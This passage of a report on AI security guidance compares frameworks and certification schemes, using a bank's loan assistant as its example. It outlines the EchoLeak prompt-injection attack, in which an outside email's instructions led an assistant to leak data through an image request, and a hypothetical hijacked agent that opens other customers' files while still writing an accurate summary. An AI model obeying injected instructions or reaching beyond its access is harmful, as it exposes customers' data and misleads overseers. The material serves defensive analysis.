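| Limited permissions | The assistant cannot open a file that its account has no right to open | The attacker misuses access that the task needs, or an administrator grants too much |
| Signed model files | The file is the one that the holder of the key approved | The key holder approved a bad file, or lost the key |
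| Isolation from outside networks | Data cannot leave by a route that does not exist | Somebody leaves a route open |

These controls are also easier to check than a filter. An engineer can read the rule that keeps the assistant out of the payroll folder, then log in as the assistant and try to open the folder. The attempt will fail again tomorrow unless somebody changes the rule. Testing a filter shows only whether it stopped the attacks used in the test.

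The guarantees depend on people setting up the controls properly, and exceptions are common. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately left its test agents with access to the open internet, and the EchoLeak researchers extracted data through a service on Microsoft's list of approved sites. A bank should therefore put more effort into looking for exceptions than into choosing between filters.

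### Whether the frameworks ask for the right things

Even an effective control does little good if the guidance mentions it too vaguely for anyone to act on. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines three documents line by line for such weaknesses: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; a data-protection toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator; and ALTAI, a European Commission checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers recorded any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, and rated how likely and how severe the consequences would be. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the more serious findings, and a reviewed finding stayed on the list only if at least three of them accepted it.

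The researchers reported 136 concerns, many of them about missing detail. For example, the ICO's toolkit suggests that organisations map their data flows but does not require it, and NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them. CSA's advice to "consider" evaluating components has the same weakness.

The individual findings are more useful than the scores. The researchers report that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the ICO's toolkit "remain unaddressed", along with 75% for ALTAI and 69% for NIST. But their formula only divides the number of concerns they rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns. It takes no account of the risks that a framework handles well, so it cannot measure what share of risks a framework leaves unaddressed. The published percentages also don't match the study's own counts:

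| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share, from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ICO's toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

By the study's own counts, the three documents are almost level, so the counts don't support the ranking. Elsewhere in the study, the figure for NIST is 56%.

Another score is meant to show how far a framework's problems come from particular causes, such as vague wording. It is the average of the causes' shares of the total risk. Because the shares add up to one, the average is one divided by the number of causes. ALTAI scores 0.33 and the other two frameworks score 0.25 because the researchers found three causes of problems in ALTAI and four in each of the others. The study nevertheless presents ALTAI's higher score as a sign of greater weakness.

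The researchers acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, that they may have missed problems and that four experts is a small panel. Some of their examples did not involve attacks, such as a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car and an algorithm that predicted British students' grades. The three documents were not written as security guidance, although the researchers argue that organisations use them that way. The results cannot be applied to CSA's Guidelines or ETSI's standard, which deal with attacks directly.

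A better audit would start from a list of attacks and check what each document requires against them. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a standard must settle which components need securing, which threats they face and what counts as adequate protection for each. CSA, ETSI and the EU have largely settled the first two. CSA lets the owner decide what is adequate, ETSI requires systems to "withstand" attacks, and the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, so a bank cannot tell from any of these when it has done enough.

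### Two compromises, and what would have stopped them

Real cases show whether the recommended measures would have helped. In 2025, researchers carried out the EchoLeak attack on an AI product. In April 2026, the attack on PyTorch Lightning compromised a supplier of software for training models. CSA had published its Guidelines before both attacks.

Before EchoLeak, Microsoft had several of the controls that guidance recommends, including an input filter, a link filter and a list of approved sites, and an assessor using a checklist would have marked all three as present.

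CSA's guideline on monitoring inputs would not have helped much. A log would have contained the email, but the email's instructions read like an ordinary business request. The guideline on responsible release, which calls for effective security checks, could have helped more. Testers free to combine small weaknesses could have found the flaw before release, since the researchers found it that way, but testers with a fixed list of known injections would probably have passed the product.

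A bank that used Copilot could not have run those tests, so its best protection was least privilege, which appears only in the annex to CSA's 2024 Guidelines. Suppose a loan officer's account could open 20,000 files but she needed only 400 for her work. Removing the unnecessary access would have cut the exposed files by 98%, although the attack would still have succeeded.

A diagram made using the taint tracing in CSA's 2026 Addendum would have revealed the problem. An outside email could reach the model, the model wrote the answer, and displaying the answer could send a request to another server. Microsoft could then have blocked that request by not automatically loading images in answers that drew on outside email. A customer could have drawn the same diagram, but would have needed Microsoft to fix the problem.

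Attackers compromised two versions of the PyTorch Lightning library. Two measures in CSA's guideline on supply chains, bills of materials and databases of known vulnerabilities, would have helped an affected bank mainly with the clean-up. A third, checking the code, could have prevented the infection, but only if the bank had reviewed each new release before installing it.

The most practical way to prevent it was for the bank to install only versions it had already approved, identified by their digital fingerprints. CSA recommends tracking versions, and its Companion Guide includes integrity checks, so a bank that strictly followed both would not have picked up the new versions automatically. It would still have been exposed if it had approved one of them that day. Waiting a week before approving a new version would reduce that danger, because other users might discover the malware first.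 But the bank would need an exception for urgent security fixes, and attackers could try to disguise a malicious release as one.

Following CSA's guideline on the development environment would have limited the damage. If the training computer had stored no permanent passwords for cloud services and had been able to connect only to a few internal machines, malicious code could have stolen less and would have had trouble sending it anywhere.

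In both cases, tighter access and fewer outside connections would have prevented the attack or reduced the loss, without a new defence inside the model. The guidance already recommends these measures, though not always where a reader would look for them. In EchoLeak, the supplier controlled the most effective measures.

### Whether adopters suffer fewer incidents

The large surveys of breaches cannot show whether following AI security guidance leads to fewer incidents. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* draws on a study of 602 organisations worldwide, all of which had suffered a breach. Such a study can compare the costs of different breaches, but it cannot show whether a control prevents them because it excludes the organisations where the control worked.

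DSIT's survey includes organisations with and without breaches, but comparing them directly would be misleading. Among large businesses, 90% required two-factor authentication and 69% had identified a breach or attack in the past year. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, the figures were 43% and 42%. Large businesses probably attract more attacks, and they are better at noticing them, so this pattern doesn't show that two-factor authentication causes breaches. A useful study would have to compare organisations with similar size, industry and monitoring.

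Such a study would also have to be large. If AI incidents affected 3% of organisations a year without the guidance and 1% with it, researchers would need about 770 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. If the rates were 0.3% and 0.1%, they would need about 7,800 in each group. Only about a fifth of the 2,112 businesses in DSIT's sample had adopted any AI tools, so even a survey of that size would be too small.

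Counting the incidents is difficult too. A bank may never learn that poisoned data caused its assistant's bad advice. Of the businesses that identified a breach or attack, only 40% reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the company. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) also points out that there is no settled way to classify weaknesses specific to AI. Two companies with the same problem might therefore record it differently.

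Singapore could produce better evidence than most countries. Owners of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents, and by the end of 2027 they must earn the highest level of the Cyber Trust mark for their other business systems. CSA could compare the incidents at organisations that were certified early with those at similar organisations that waited. The comparison would be imperfect because early adopters may have been more careful to begin with, but it would be much better evidence than agreement among experts.

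### What the Cyber Trust mark certifies

In April 2025, CSA extended two existing certification marks to cover cloud services, AI and industrial control systems (CSA, 2025). Cyber Essentials, the simpler mark, now includes advice on finding out which AI tools employees have brought to work on their own. The Cyber Trust mark is for organisations with more complex systems and higher risks.

An organisation that wants the Cyber Trust mark rates how each attack on a list would affect it. In one of the AI scenarios, an attacker manipulates the organisation's language model through prompt injection. The ratings help the organisation choose one of five levels of preparedness, which cover between 10 and 22 areas of security. An independent assessor then examines its documents and checks whether it has implemented the measures and they are effective. According to CSA's *Certification for the Cyber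 Trust mark*, the certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year. CSA has appointed 13 companies to do the assessments, and 12 of them may assess AI security.

Certification is firmer evidence than a company's own claim to follow the Guidelines, because an outside assessor has examined how the company works. Its value for AI depends on how thorough the assessor is. CSA offers small companies and non-profits up to S$450 towards the AI part of their first certification, which would not pay for much testing by simulated attack. CSA also last updated the certification documents in April 2025, more than a year before it published the Addendum on agents. A bank could therefore hold the mark without having traced untrusted data through its loan assistant.

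In 2025 CSA was considering whether organisations with access to sensitive data should need one of the two marks to obtain licences or bid for government contracts. If CSA introduces this requirement, more companies will have an assessor look at their AI systems, but some will do only the minimum needed to pass. One charity told DSIT that it was considering a British certificate as "a means to an end" because insurers increasingly asked for it.

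Britain has no equivalent for AI yet, but the UK Government wrote its implementation guide partly to support specifications that could be used in future certification programmes.

### Testing the agent itself

Certification covers an organisation, so somebody still has to test the assistant. IMDA's voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (January 2026) drew on tests by more than 30 companies. The kit covers four risks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*: false statements, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The last two are the most directly relevant to security.

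IMDA followed it on 14 October 2026 with a guide to testing agents before deployment. AsiaOne describes four steps:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design tests for them.
3. Analyse the results and the agent's logs.
4. Keep monitoring the agent, and test it again.

IMDA also wants testers to examine everything an agent does during a task, as well as its final answer. This matters for security because a hijacked agent can still complete its assigned task. The bank's assistant might open three other customers' files and then write an accurate summary of a loan application, and a tester who read only the summary would pass the assistant.

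Testing the whole application is important for a similar reason. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* notes that much AI testing focuses on the underlying models. A supplier tests its model in its own environment, but the bank has connected the model to a document store and an email account and added its own instructions.

On the same day, the AI Verify Foundation launched a programme to accredit firms that test AI. It evaluates their technical, operational and financial condition, and accreditation lasts one year. The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Each firm is accredited for particular skills, so the bank would have to check that these include attacking agents through documents. Accreditation is evidence that a firm can test competently, but it does not mean that the products the firm has tested are secure.

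### How long a passed test remains valid

Suppose an accredited firm makes 300 attempts to hijack the bank's assistant, and all of them fail. If the attempts were independent and representative of real attacks, the bank could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who sent 300 emails would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The firm would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures, to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%.

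Real attacks are unlikely to match those in the test, because attackers look for whatever the testers left out. If the supplier learns which attacks are in the test, it can also train the model to resist those in particular, which will raise the score more than it improves security. In *On AI Security*, Schneier recommends a report arguing that maximising a benchmark score cannot make an AI system secure. According to the report, software security moved over 30 years from testing finished products towards standards for how companies build them. That is a good argument against relying on a single score, but a good process can also produce a system that fails, so the bank needs both tests and process standards.

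Every update weakens the result further. The 300 failed attempts tested one model with one set of instructions and tools. If the supplier replaces the model in March, the February test shows only that the previous version resisted those attacks. An assistant that changes every month goes through about 12 versions between annual audits for the Cyber Trust mark, and about 36 during the life of the certificate. IMDA's advice to keep retesting is therefore essential, but it works only if the bank knows when the model has changed.

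Test results for ordinary code stay valid longer. If the document store refuses to give the assistant a restricted file, it will also refuse a new model, because its decision does not depend on the model. The bank needs to repeat that test only when somebody changes the store, the assistant's account or its tools. It would have to repeat the hijacking attempts whenever the model or its instructions changed, so it should require the supplier to announce updates in advance and allow time to test them.
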